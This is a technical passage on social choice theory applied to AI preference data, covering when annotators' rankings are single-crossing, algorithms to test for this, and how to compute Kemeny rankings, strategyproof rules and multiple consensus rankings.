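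Four annotators who rank $abcd$, $abdc$, $bacd$ and $badc$ give an example of the opposite case. Their rankings are single-peaked on the line $c, b, a, d$ but not single-crossing. The annotators all place $a$ and $b$ above $c$ and $d$, and disagree independently about the order within each of those pairs. For $a$ and $b$ to switch only once, $abcd$ and $abdc$ must fill one half of the annotator ordering. For $c$ and $d$ to switch only once, $abcd$ and $bacd$ must fill one half. No ordering meets both conditions.

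Single-peaked preferences also rule out majority cycles, and for long lists they allow more distinct rankings. A fixed line of nine responses is compatible with $2^8 = 256$ different rankings, while a single-crossing profile can contain at most 37. But single-peakedness requires the responses themselves to fit on a line. Free-form answers to an open question differ in many ways at once, and it is easier to imagine annotators who differ mainly in how much they care about one of those differences.

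### Annotators who differ in one weight

Suppose that all annotators agree on how helpful and how harmless each response is, but give harmlessness different weights. Annotator $i$ scores response $x$ as

$$h(x) + w_i\, s(x),$$

where $h$ is helpfulness, $s$ is harmlessness and $w_i$ is the annotator's weight. If $b$ is more harmless than $a$, annotator $i$ ranks $a$ above $b$ exactly when

$$w_i < \frac{h(a)-h(b)}{s(b)-s(a)}.$$

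As with the tax rates, this threshold doesn't depend on the annotator. Annotators whose weight is below it prefer $a$, and those above it prefer $b$. If the two responses are equally harmless, all annotators rank them by helpfulness, so their order never switches. Sorting the annotators by weight therefore gives a single-crossing order, provided that no annotator's weight falls exactly on a threshold, which would create a tie.

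Take four responses $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$, with helpfulness 4, 3, 2 and 0 and harmlessness 0, 2, 3 and 4. Five annotators have the weights in the table.

| Weight $w$ | Scores of $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ | Ranking | Pairs that have switched since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4, 3.4, 2.6, 0.8 | $ABCD$ | |
| 0.6 | 4, 4.2, 3.8, 2.4 | $BACD$ | $A,B$ (at $w=0.5$) |
| 0.8 | 4, 4.6, 4.4, 3.2 | $BCAD$ | $A,C$ (at $w=0.67$) |
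| 1.2 | 4, 5.4, 5.6, 4.8 | $CBDA$ | $A,D$ and $B,C$ (both at $w=1$) |
| 2.5 | 4, 8, 9.5, 10 | $DCBA$ | $B,D$ (at $w=1.5$) and $C,D$ (at $w=2$) |

Each of the six pairs switches order once, so the last annotator's ranking is the reverse of the first's. A weight between 1.5 and 2 would give a sixth ranking, $CDBA$, which none of the five annotators holds.

The scores don't have to be linear in the weight. Elkind and colleagues call the general condition *increasing differences*. The annotators vary in a single trait, and as that trait rises, the advantage of one response over another always moves in the same direction, so it can cross zero at most once. In economic models the trait might be income, productivity or years of education.

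The argument fails when there is a second trait. Suppose $a$ and $b$ differ only in tone, $c$ and $d$ differ only in length, and taste in tone is independent of taste in length. A large enough group of annotators will then contain people who rank $abcd$, $abdc$, $bacd$ and $badc$, the four rankings that cannot be arranged along a line so that each pair switches order at most once. Random mistakes have a similar effect, since an annotator who misjudges one pair may create a second switch.

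### Two quick tests

The quickest check is to count how many different rankings the profile contains. Walking along a single-crossing line, at least one pair of responses must switch whenever the ranking changes, and that pair can't switch again. There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so at most

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}+1$$

different rankings can appear.

| Responses | Possible rankings | Most that a single-crossing profile can contain |
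|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 7 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 37 |

A profile with more than this many different rankings is not single-crossing. This test can only rule out a profile when there are more annotators than the limit. With four responses the limit is seven, so five annotators can't exceed it however they rank the responses. With nine responses, it would take at least 38 annotators.

With three annotators, a complete answer is nearly as easy. Every pair of responses on which they don't all agree splits them two to one, so one annotator is outvoted. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be the number of pairs on which each annotator is the one outvoted. Two annotators disagree on a pair exactly when one of them is outvoted there, so their Kendall tau distance is the sum of their two counts, for example

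$$\mathrm{KT}(\succ_1,\succ_2) = u_1+u_2.$$

An annotator in the middle of a single-crossing line of three can never be outvoted, because that would require the pair to switch twice. So the profile is single-crossing exactly when one of the counts is zero. If it is $u_2$, then

$$\mathrm{KT}(\succ_1,\succ_3) = \mathrm{KT}(\succ_1,\succ_2)+\mathrm{KT}(\succ_2,\succ_3),$$

which means that the second annotator lies between the other two in Kendall tau distance. In the Condorcet cycle $abc$, $bca$, $cab$, each annotator is outvoted once, so the profile fails.

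Passing this test is weak evidence of structure when annotators rank only a few responses. Three annotators ranking three responses at random would pass 94% of the time, because only a Condorcet cycle fails. They would pass 66% of the time with four responses and 37% with five. A developer who finds that most prompts with three annotators and three or four responses are single-crossing has therefore learned little about the annotators.

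### The recognition algorithm

For larger profiles, trying every order of the annotators is out of the question: ten annotators have 1.8 million orders, even counting an order and its reverse as one. The survey by Elkind and colleagues includes an algorithm that avoids this search and takes $O(mn \log m)$ time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than $mn\log m$. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, simplified it to three stages:

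1. Pick any annotator and find the ranking furthest from theirs in Kendall tau distance. Call it $x$.
2. Sort all the annotators by their distance from $x$.
3. Go through the sorted list and check, for each annotator $i$ and the next one $i+1$, that
$$\mathrm{KT}(x,\succ_i)+\mathrm{KT}(\succ_i,\succ_{i+1})=\mathrm{KT}(x,\succ_{i+1}).$$

The first two stages work because moving along a single-crossing line away from any annotator, in either direction, can only add pairs on which the rankings differ from that annotator's. The ranking furthest from a given annotator's must therefore be at one end of the line, and sorting by distance from that end puts everyone else in order. If the profile is not single-crossing, the first two stages still produce a list, but the third stage rejects it, because the two distances add up exactly only if every pair that has switched between $x$ and annotator $i$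 stays switched for annotator $i+1$.

Suppose the five rankings from the earlier example arrive in no particular order, and the developer starts from $BCAD$. Its distances to $BACD$, $ABCD$, $CBDA$ and $DCBA$ are 1, 2, 2 and 4, so $x$ is $DCBA$, the farthest ranking. Sorting by distance from $DCBA$ gives $DCBA$ (0), $CBDA$ (2), $BCAD$ (4), $BACD$ (5) and $ABCD$ (6). The distances between neighbours are 2, 2, 1 and 1, and their running totals are 2, 4, 5 and 6, which match the distances from $DCBA$ as required. The algorithm has recovered the order of the annotators' weights, from highest to lowest, without using the weights or the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

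Adding a sixth annotator who ranks $ACBD$ makes the check fail. $ACBD$ and $BACD$ are both 5 away from $DCBA$, so they are adjacent in the sorted list, but they are 2 apart, and $5+2 \neq 5$. No other order of the six would pass.

Merge sort can find the distance between two rankings in $O(m\log m)$ steps by sorting one into the order of the other and counting the swaps. The algorithm spends most of its running time computing about three of these distances per annotator. Baharav and colleagues note that a faster way of counting swaps would cut the total to $O(mn\sqrt{\log m})$. The survey by Elkind and colleagues lists as an open problem whether $O(mn)$ is possible, which is roughly the time it takes to read the rankings.

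These refinements matter little for preference data. With nine responses, comparing two rankings pair by pair takes 36 steps, so testing five annotators' rankings takes about 540. At a billion steps per second, a developer could test the rankings for 100,000 such prompts in well under a second.

The order the algorithm finds is unique, except that it can be reversed and annotators with identical rankings can be swapped. The first annotator differs from the second on some pair of responses, and everyone further along must agree with the second. The first annotator is therefore alone on that pair and must be at one end of any valid order. Removing that annotator and repeating the argument fixes the rest of the order. By contrast, a single-peaked profile can fit exponentially many orders of the responses. If a large group of annotators passes the single-crossing test, the order is a finding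 about the group that a developer can compare with other information, such as the annotators' expertise or stated priorities.

### Short proofs of failure

If a profile isn't single-crossing, a small part of it is enough to show why. Robert Bredereck, Jiehua Chen and Gerhard Woeginger proved in 2013 that every failure contains at least one of two patterns:

- Three annotators, each of whom is outvoted by the other two on some pair of responses.
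- Four annotators and two pairs of responses, such that the four annotators hold all four possible combinations of opinions on those pairs.

The first pattern is a failure of the three-annotator test. Testing every group of three is not enough, because it can miss the second pattern. For example, any three of the annotators who ranked $abcd$, $abdc$, $bacd$ and $badc$ pass, but all four together are not single-crossing. The annotator who ranked $ACBD$ in the previous example also creates the second pattern, because $ACBD$, $ABCD$, $BACD$ and $CBDA$ cover all four combinations of opinions on $A$ versus $B$ and $B$ versus $C$.

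Baharav and colleagues show how to find one of these patterns in the same order of time as the test. Neither pattern involves more than six responses, so if a developer splits the responses into seven groups, at least one group can be deleted without removing the pattern. Rerunning the test without each group in turn shows which one. Repeating this shrinks the list by about a seventh each time, so the total work stays within a constant multiple of the first round. The developer then does the same with the annotators. This leaves a few annotators and responses that someone can inspect by hand, for instance to see whether the conflict comes from a labelling error or from a second trait on which annotators differ.

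### Ties and missing comparisons

All of these tests assume complete rankings without ties, but annotators often mark two responses as equally good or see only some of the responses to a prompt. A test must then determine whether the ties can be broken and the gaps filled in a way that makes the profile single-crossing. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2015), in *The Complexity of Recognizing Incomplete Single-Crossing Preferences*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed solution is quick to check. This holds even if the only gaps are ties.

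Incomplete rankings are hard to test partly because their gaps interact. The 2015 paper by Elkind and colleagues gives an example with three responses and four annotators. The first ranks $abc$, the second says only that $c$ is better than $b$, the third only that $b$ is better than $a$, and the fourth only that $a$ is better than $c$. In this order, no pair visibly switches twice. But $b$ and $c$ have switched by the second annotator, and $a$ and $b$ by the third, so the fourth must prefer $c$ to $b$ and $b$ to $a$. The fourth would then have to prefer $c$ to $a$, which contradicts their stated preference. Swapping the third and fourth annotators removes the contradiction here, but a computer may have to search through many orders to find one that works.

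The difficulty of testing depends on the kind of gaps in the rankings and on whether the developer already has a candidate order of the annotators, for example from a questionnaire about how much each one values harmlessness.

| Labels | Testing a given order of annotators | Finding an order |
|---|---|---|
| Complete rankings | Easy | Easy |
| Favourites ranked, the rest left out | Easy | Easy in special cases, otherwise open in 2015 |
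| Ties that could hide a preference | Open in 2015, easy if gaps are few | NP-complete |
| Any missing comparisons | Open in 2015, easy if gaps are few | NP-complete |
| Ties or gaps treated as real indifference | Easy | Easy |

One of the special cases in the second row arises when the developer knows one annotator's complete ranking and that this annotator belongs at an end of the line. The last row uses a stricter definition, in which annotators who are indifferent between two responses must stand between those who prefer one and those who prefer the other. This is reasonable if a tie means that the annotator sees no difference, but less so if annotators press the tie button to save time.

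*Stable Roommates with Narcissistic, Single-Peaked, and Single-Crossing Preferences* (2019) shows that testing whether rankings are single-crossing is also NP-complete when the rankings are incomplete but contain no ties. Single-peakedness is somewhat easier to test. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (Fitzsimmons and Lackner, 2019) gives polynomial-time tests for rankings with ties, but the problem is again NP-complete when rankings can have arbitrary gaps.

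Some chatbots collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on each response instead of a ranking. Social choice theorists call the equivalent ballots *approval votes*. Although these labels are coarser than rankings, *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether single-crossing rankings could have produced them. No finite list of forbidden patterns can identify every set of approval votes that fails this test.

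NP-completeness is not much of an obstacle for a single prompt. Five annotators can be ordered in only 60 ways, counting an order and its reverse as one, so a program can try them all. The more serious problem is that one prompt's labels may contain too little information to give a meaningful answer.

### One comparison per annotator

If each annotator compares only two of the responses to a prompt, their answers are always compatible with single-crossing preferences. Any ranking of the responses, such as $abcd$, disagrees with its reverse, $dcba$, on every pair, so each answer agrees with one of the two. We can give each annotator the ranking that matches their answer and place everyone with $abcd$ to the left of everyone with $dcba$. Each pair of responses then switches order at most once from left to right. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the annotators' preferences are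 single-crossing, however many annotators there are.

Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help. Consider two large populations of annotators. In the first, half rank three responses $abc$ and half rank them $cba$, which is a single-crossing profile. In the second, all six rankings are equally common, which is not single-crossing because a single-crossing profile over three responses contains at most four different rankings. If a developer asks each annotator about one pair, both populations split 50–50 on every pair, so the two datasets look identical. Asking each annotator to rank all three responses would distinguish the populations almost immediately.

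More generally, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) state in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that pairwise comparisons can't identify how preferences are distributed among annotators who differ, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) accordingly argue for collecting preferences among three responses when developers don't know each annotator's type. If an annotator compares all three pairs among three responses and answers consistently, the comparisons give the same information as a ranking.

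Anonymous comparisons also don't show whether the annotators really disagree. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that produce a 50–50 split on a pair. The annotators might all be answering at random, half might firmly prefer one response and half the other, or all might be indifferent and pick one only because the form requires it. Only the second situation gives any reason to order the annotators along a line.

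Two changes to data collection would separate these cases. The first is to ask some annotators the same question twice. If annotators are firmly split, two of them disagree half the time, but none contradicts their own earlier answer. If they answer at random, they disagree with themselves as often as with one another. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates measures exactly how much of the disagreement is lasting. Their model assumes that an annotator's two answers are linked only by the annotator's settled leanings, so annotators who remember and repeat their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is. The second change is to let annotators abstain, which reveals how many are indifferent. A developer needs both changes to tell all three cases apart, because neither measures what the other does.

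A developer can still compute a Kemeny ranking from anonymous comparisons, because comparisons from a representative sample of annotators are enough to estimate the majority margins. But if the estimated margins contain no cycle, the developer can't tell whether single-crossing preferences are the reason, and so has no grounds to expect that the next prompt will also produce no cycle.

### One order per prompt or one for all

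The test so far applies to the rankings for one prompt. For a dataset with thousands of prompts, there are two conditions that are easy to confuse. The weaker condition is that each prompt has a single-crossing order of its annotators, which may differ from prompt to prompt, and the stronger condition is that the same order works for all prompts.

For example, suppose three annotators rank the responses to one prompt $abc$, $bac$ and $cba$. The second annotator must come in the middle of any single-crossing order, because each of the others is outvoted on some pair of responses. On another prompt, the same annotators rank the responses $edf$, $def$ and $fed$, so the first annotator must come in the middle. Each prompt therefore passes the test on its own, but no order of the annotators works for both.

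Aggregation needs only the weaker condition, because the Kemeny rule treats each prompt separately. The stronger condition requires that one trait explain the annotators' disagreements on every subject. It holds in the one-weight model if each annotator keeps the same weight for every prompt. It can fail if some annotators care much more about harmlessness in medical advice than in fiction, while others do the reverse. A common order would put the same annotator in the middle for every prompt and let a developer learn something about the annotators' positions on one prompt from their rankings on another.

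Testing for a common order requires no new algorithm if all the annotators have ranked the responses to all the prompts. Baharav and colleagues describe a construction for a series of yes-or-no questions that also works for rankings. Each annotator gets one long ranking that puts all the responses to the first prompt above all the responses to the second, and so on. These rankings all put responses to different prompts in the same order, so those pairs never switch. The long rankings are therefore single-crossing exactly when a common order exists. They don't need to be written out, because the distance between two of them is the sum of the distances between the two annotators' rankings for each prompt.

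A single two-response prompt can never fail the test, but a set of them can, because there may be no one order of the annotators that fits them all. Five annotators can answer a two-response prompt in $2^5=32$ ways, and only 10 of these fit any given order. Either all five agree (2 ways), or the order splits at one of four places, with a different response preferred on each side (8 ways). If the annotators answered at random, their answers to ten prompts would all fit a given order about nine times in a million, and would fit at least one of the 60 possible orders less than once in a thousand. The philosopher Christian List studied the same condition for groups that vote on several propositions and called it *unidimensional alignment*.

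The test becomes hard again when different annotators label different prompts, as usually happens with a large workforce. The NP-completeness proof in the 2015 paper by Elkind and colleagues uses a construction equivalent to this case. It has many prompts with three responses each, and three annotators rank the responses to each prompt as $abc$, $bac$ and $cba$. Each prompt passes the test on its own and requires only that the annotator who ranked $bac$ be placed between the other two. Deciding whether a single ordering of the annotators can meet all of these requirements is the *betweenness* problem, which Jaroslav Opatrny proved NP-complete in 1979. A developer can avoid the search by also giving every annotator the same small set of prompts and running the fast test on those.

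## Computing the Kemeny and Slater rankings

If an odd number of annotators have single-crossing rankings, the Kemeny ranking is that of the middle annotator in the single-crossing order. A developer who doesn't know this order can find the Kemeny ranking almost as quickly, as long as the majority preferences contain no cycle. Single-crossing preferences therefore matter more for guaranteeing in advance that there is no cycle than for speeding up the computation.

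### The representative voter theorem

Number the annotators from 1 to $n$ along a single-crossing line, and let $n=2k-1$. Annotator $k$ is the *median annotator*, with $k-1$ others on each side. In 1991 Paul Rothstein proved that the median annotator's ranking is identical to the majority relation. The proof is short:

1. Take any two responses $a$ and $b$, and suppose the median annotator ranks $a$ above $b$.
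2. The pair switches at most once along the line, so the annotators who rank $b$ above $a$ are all on the same side of the median annotator.
3. Each side has only $k-1$ annotators, so at most $k-1$ prefer $b$.
4. The other annotators, at least $k$ of the $2k-1$, prefer $a$. This is a majority.

The majority agrees with the median annotator on every pair, so the majority relation is that annotator's ranking and has no cycles. Rothstein called this result the representative voter theorem. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, credits Kevin Roberts and Jean-Michel Grandmont with an earlier version from the 1970s, in which the median voter's favourite option beats every other.

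The median annotator's ranking is the only Kemeny ranking. A ranking's total distance from the annotators' rankings is a fixed sum plus the margins of the majorities it reverses. The median annotator's ranking reverses none, while any other ranking reverses at least one and so has a higher total, because every margin is at least 1 when the number of annotators is odd. The median annotator's ranking is also the only Slater ranking, because a Slater ranking reverses as few majorities as possible.

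In the earlier example, five annotators with different weights on harmlessness ranked four responses $ABCD$, $BACD$, $BCAD$, $CBDA$ and $DCBA$. The third ranking, $BCAD$, is the median, so it is the Kemeny ranking. Counting the votes on each pair confirms this.

| Pair | Votes | Majority prefers | Annotators outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 1 to 4 | $B$ | 1 |
| $A$, $C$ | 2 to 3 | $C$ | 2 |
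| $A$, $D$ | 3 to 2 | $A$ | 2 |
| $B$, $C$ | 3 to 2 | $B$ | 2 |
| $B$, $D$ | 4 to 1 | $B$ | 1 |
| $C$, $D$ | 4 to 1 | $C$ | 1 |

The last column adds up to 9, the total distance of $BCAD$ from the five rankings ($2+1+0+2+4$). The next best rankings, $CBAD$, $BACD$ and $BCDA$, each reverse one majority with a margin of 1 and have a total distance of 10.

A developer may also want to know how close the other responses came to first place. In *Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2019) define a response's Kemeny score as the smallest total distance of any ranking that puts it first. They show that this score can also be computed in polynomial time when preferences are single-crossing. When the majorities contain no cycle, moving the response to the top of the majority ranking and leaving the others in order gives a ranking with this smallest distance. The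 scores here are 9 for $B$, 10 for $C$, 13 for $A$ and 16 for $D$. If the median annotator reversed their order of $B$ and $C$, $C$ would come first.

Several other voting rules give the same result. *Single-Peaked Opinion Updates* (Bredereck, George and colleagues, 2022) points out that rules that differ only in how they handle cycles in the majority graph agree when there are none. It lists Kemeny's and Slater's rules, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle. The paper discusses single-peaked preferences, but the same reasoning applies to single-crossing ones. *RRC*'s version of ranked pairs would therefore return the exact Kemeny ranking. Minimax, which ranks responses by their worst pairwise defeat, can still differ. In the example, it ties $A$ with $D$ because each one's worst defeat is by 3, against $B$, even though a majority prefers $A$ to $D$.

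### Even numbers and weighted annotators

With $n=2k$ annotators, a pair has a strict majority exactly when the two middle annotators, $k$ and $k+1$, agree about it. If both rank $a$ above $b$, the annotators who disagree are all on one side of the middle two, so there are at most $k-1$ of them and $a$ wins. If the middle two disagree, the switch happens between them and the vote is tied.

Elkind and colleagues show that the Kemeny rankings are then all the rankings that respect every strict majority. If we remove the annotator who ranked $ABCD$ from the earlier five, the two in the middle are those who ranked $BCAD$ and $CBDA$. Both rank $B$ and $C$ above $A$ and $D$, but they disagree about the order of $B$ and $C$ and the order of $A$ and $D$. This gives four Kemeny rankings, $BCAD$, $BCDA$, $CBAD$ and $CBDA$, each with a total distance of 7, although no annotator gave $BCDA$ or $CBAD$.

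Ties between pairs can't always be broken independently. If one middle annotator ranks $abc$ and the other ranks $cab$, then $a$ beats $b$, while $c$ ties with both. Putting $c$ above $a$ but below $b$ would force $b$ above $a$, so only $abc$, $acb$ and $cab$ are Kemeny rankings. If the two middle annotators have opposite rankings, every pair is tied and every ranking is a Kemeny ranking. A developer who needs only one Kemeny ranking can always use either middle annotator's, since neither contradicts a strict majority. Slater's rule gives the same set of rankings.

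The theorem also works if some annotators, such as experts, count for more than others. An annotator with a weight of 3 is equivalent to three annotators with the same ranking, who can stand next to each other on the line without adding any switches. The median annotator is the one with less than half the total weight on each side. If the annotator who ranked $DCBA$ has a weight of 3 and the other four have a weight of 1, the total is 7. The fourth annotator has a weight of 3 on each side and is therefore the median, so the Kemeny ranking becomes $CBDA$. If the total weight splits exactly in half between two neighbours on the line, both are medians and the rules for an even number of annotators apply.

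### Sorting by majorities

None of this requires a developer to find the line, because the majority relation can be computed directly from the votes:

1. For each pair of responses, count the annotators on each side and record which response has a strict majority, if either does.
2. Find a response that no remaining response beats. Give it the next place in the ranking and remove it.
3. Repeat the second step until no responses remain. If every remaining response loses to another, the majorities contain a cycle.

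If the procedure finishes, its ranking contradicts no strict majority, so it is both a Kemeny and a Slater ranking. In the example, this ranking is $B$, $C$, $A$, $D$. With an odd number of annotators, we can simply sort the responses by how many others they beat, which is Copeland's method. The majorities contain no cycle exactly when these numbers are all different. In the example they are 3 for $B$, 2 for $C$, 1 for $A$ and 0 for $D$.

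Counting the pairwise preferences takes $nm(m-1)/2$ steps. The rest of the computation takes about $m^2$ steps if the program keeps track of how many remaining responses beat each one, for a total of $O(nm^2)$. Five annotators ranking nine responses need about 260 steps, so 100,000 such prompts would take a few hundredths of a second at a billion steps per second. Finding the line first and then reading off the median takes $O(mn\log m)$ steps, which is faster for very long lists, but counting every pair takes only a few milliseconds even with 1,000 responses and five annotators.

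When the procedure finds a cycle, the responses it has already placed can keep their positions, because moving an unbeaten response to the top never increases the total distance. Only the remaining responses need the slower exact methods. Unlike the fast test for single-crossing, the procedure also works on scattered comparisons.

### Sufficient but not necessary

Single-crossing preferences rule out cycles, but many profiles without cycles are not single-crossing. Suppose three annotators broadly share the ranking $abcd$, but each swaps a different pair of neighbours, giving $bacd$, $acbd$ and $abdc$. Two of the three take the shared view on every pair, so the majority relation is $abcd$, and its total distance from the three rankings is 3. Each annotator is outvoted once, so the profile is not single-crossing. Occasional mistakes can easily produce this pattern. A developer who applied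 the Kemeny rule only to single-crossing profiles would needlessly reject this one.

Nobody in this example holds the majority ranking. In *Condorcet Domains, Median Graphs and the Single-Crossing Property*, Puppe and Slinko (2015) prove that if every odd-sized group of voters with rankings from a permitted set includes someone who agrees with the majority on every pair, then the set is either single-crossing or one of a special family of sets with exactly four rankings. The set containing $abcd$, $abdc$, $bacd$ and $badc$ belongs to this family and is not single-crossing.

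A weaker condition than single-crossing is enough to avoid cycles. Puppe and Slinko restate this condition, called *value restriction*, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1966. Among any three responses, there must be one that the permitted rankings never place first of the three, never place second, or never place last. A set of rankings meets this condition exactly when no group of annotators, whatever its size, can produce a cycle using rankings from the set. Single-crossing and single-peaked sets both satisfy value restriction, but other sets that satisfy it can contain more rankings. With four responses, a single-crossing set has at most seven rankings and a single-peaked set at most eight, while the largest set that never produces a cycle has nine.

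A profile can avoid cycles without value restriction if some rankings are much more common than others. If five annotators rank $abc$, one ranks $bca$ and one ranks $cab$, the majority relation is $abc$, even though these three rankings make up the standard Condorcet cycle.

Some restrictions guarantee a best response but don't make the full ranking easy to compute. Elkind and colleagues give the example of preferences single-peaked on a tree, where the responses lie on a branching structure instead of a line. Adding a new response that everyone ranks first turns any profile into one of these. The new response wins every vote, but ranking the others is as hard as before. Training a reward model requires the order of all the responses, so a developer would need a restriction that rules out every cycle.

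### A guarantee before labelling

A developer who counts majorities must pay for the labels before learning whether there is a cycle. If there is good reason to believe that annotators differ in a single trait, such as the weight they give to harmlessness, the developer knows in advance that no prompt will produce a cycle. Removing annotators or responses from a single-crossing profile leaves it single-crossing, so the guarantee still holds.

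An absence of cycles alone is more fragile. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, two annotators rank $abc$, one $bca$ and one $cab$. Majorities prefer $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, while $a$ and $c$ tie, so there is no cycle. Removing one of the $abc$ annotators leaves the standard Condorcet cycle.

### Fewer questions to annotators

Knowing the line can also reduce labelling. Learning one annotator's ranking of $m$ responses takes on the order of $m\log m$ pairwise questions, as sorting a list does. With nine responses it can take 19 questions, so 999 annotators would need about 19,000.

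Dey and Misra (2016), in *Preference Elicitation For Single Crossing Domain*, show how to ask fewer questions. If the developer knows the order of the annotators and can question them at any time, a binary search finds where the preference between each pair switches. The developer asks the first annotator about the pair, then someone in the middle, then someone in the half of the line that must contain the switch, and so on. This takes at most 11 questions per pair for 999 annotators, or 396 in total, and reveals everyone's complete ranking. In general, the number of questions grows as $m^2\log n$.

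Annotators may instead arrive one at a time in the order of the line. Dey and Misra then use each annotator's ranking as a first guess at the next one's. Confirming that two neighbours have the same ranking takes $m-1$ questions, and each pair of responses that has switched order adds one more. Since no pair switches twice, there are at most $m(m-1)/2$ extra questions over the whole line. For 999 annotators and nine responses, the total is about 8,000 questions.

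If the developer doesn't know the order, the savings are smaller. Dey later gave a method, which also covers some more general preferences, that needs on the order of

$$mn + \min(m^2,n)\,m\log m$$

questions. The first term is a number of questions proportional to $m$ for each annotator. The second is what it would cost to sort every distinct ranking once, since a single-crossing profile has at most about $m^2/2$ of them. No method can do better than $mn+m\log m$, apart from constant factors.

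These methods help most with large groups. For five annotators and four responses, the binary search needs up to 24 questions, compared with 25 for sorting each ranking separately. The methods also assume that annotators make no mistakes. One wrong answer early in a binary search can give hundreds of annotators the wrong preference on that pair, which is a serious risk given how often participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted themselves.

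A developer who knows the line and wants only the Kemeny ranking can question just the median annotator. This takes up to 19 questions for nine responses, however many annotators there are. But any mistake the median annotator makes will then affect the result, because there are no other votes to correct it.

### Resistance to strategic labelling

Annotators who care how a model behaves might misreport their preferences to influence that behavior. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that this is hard to prevent. If a rule picks a winner from three or more options, any of which could win, and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter always decides the outcome or some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

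Saporiti and Tohmé (2006), in *Single-crossing, strategic voting and the median choice rule*, found that when preferences are single-crossing, choosing the median voter's favourite is *group strategyproof*, meaning that no group can lie in a way that gives all its members an outcome they prefer. To see why when $n$ is odd, suppose $x$ wins and a group of annotators all prefer $y$. They already vote for $y$ against $x$, so lying cannot increase $y$'s support. As long as the reports still produce no cycle, $x$ still beats $y$, so $y$ cannot win. The argument extends to the full ranking because an annotator who lies about a pair can only change its order to the one they don't prefer.

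The requirement that the reports produce no cycle is essential. Suppose that two annotators rank $abc$, two $bca$ and three $cba$. This profile is single-crossing and the median ranking is $bca$, so $b$ wins. If the last three annotators lie and report $cab$, the majorities form a cycle. The weakest majority is the one for $b$ over $c$, so the Kemeny rule reverses it and returns $cab$, which makes their favourite, $c$, the winner.

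Saporiti rules this out by assuming that everyone knows a fixed single-crossing set of rankings and may report only rankings from that set. In practice, the developer would have to announce the permitted rankings before labelling begins and reject all others, which is difficult when every prompt has new responses. With an even number of annotators, the developer must also decide in advance which of the two middle favourites wins.

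Saporiti identifies the other rules that resist manipulation in this setting, among those that treat all annotators alike and choose any response that all of them rank first. Each rule adds $n-1$ fixed ballots to the annotators' favourites and takes the median of them all. A fixed ballot must name a response that some permitted ranking puts first. Within that limit, developers can choose the fixed ballots to favour caution. With the five annotators above, four fixed ballots for $D$, the most harmless response, would make the rule choose the most harmless response that any annotator ranks first. If preferences are single-peaked instead, the fixed ballots can name any response.

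### More than one consensus ranking

A developer who plans to train several reward models for different groups of users may want more than one consensus ranking. The *$k$-Kemeny* problem is to choose $k$ rankings so that the total distance from each annotator to the nearest one is as small as possible. With $k=1$ it is the ordinary Kemeny problem. (Here $k$ is the number of consensus rankings, not the position of the median annotator.)

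In *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*, Faliszewski, Sornat and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any $k$ when the profile is single-crossing. Their algorithm takes time proportional to $nm+n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Distances add up along a single-crossing line, so each annotator can be given a position equal to their distance from one end. The five annotators in the example are at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6. Choosing $k$ rankings then amounts to choosing $k$ points on the line that minimize the annotators' total distance to their nearest point, and the best point for each group of annotators is its median. For $k=2$, the best groups are the first three annotators and the last two. Choosing the rankings $BACD$ and $CBDA$ reduces the total distance from 9 with one ranking to 4.

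Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-complete for single-peaked preferences, even when $k=2$. Their proof uses annotators who agree on everything except the order within separate pairs of responses, and who may order those pairs in any combination. Each annotator's ranking can then be written as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each pair. Finding a single consensus ranking is easy, because it is enough to follow the majority on each digit. Finding two requires dividing the strings into two groups of similar ones, a clustering problem already known to be NP-hard.

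This difference has little practical effect for a small group of annotators. Faliszewski and colleagues also give an algorithm for any set of rankings that never produces a cycle. The algorithm's running time grows as $3^n$ times a polynomial, where $n$ is the number of annotators, and $3^n$ is only 243 for five annotators.

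## What stays easy when rankings are not quite single-crossing

One annotator with unusual tastes, or one careless mistake, can stop a profile from being single-crossing, but the Kemeny ranking may still be easy to find. Several looser restrictions also rule out majority cycles, and a developer can sometimes quickly find, or closely approximate, the Kemeny ranking of a profile that is almost single-crossing. Under other restrictions that look just as natural, finding the Kemeny ranking is still NP-hard.

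| Restriction on the rankings | Finding a Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|
| Single-peaked, group-separable or value-restricted | Easy |
| Single-crossing on a tree | Easy |
| Two-crossing | NP-hard |
| Single-peaked on a tree | Easy for first place, NP-hard for the full ranking |
| Annotators and responses are points on a plane | NP-hard |

### Restrictions that rule out cycles

In most of the easy cases, the same argument rules out majority cycles. Suppose majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. Any two majorities share at least one annotator, so someone belongs to both of the first two and ranks the three responses $abc$. By the same reasoning, someone ranks them $bca$ and someone ranks them $cab$. Each response therefore comes first for one of these annotators, second for another and last for the third. Sen's value restriction forbids this, because it requires that, among any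 three responses, at least one is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked last. Neither this cycle nor a longer one can occur, so the majority relation gives the Kemeny ranking, up to ties when $n$ is even.

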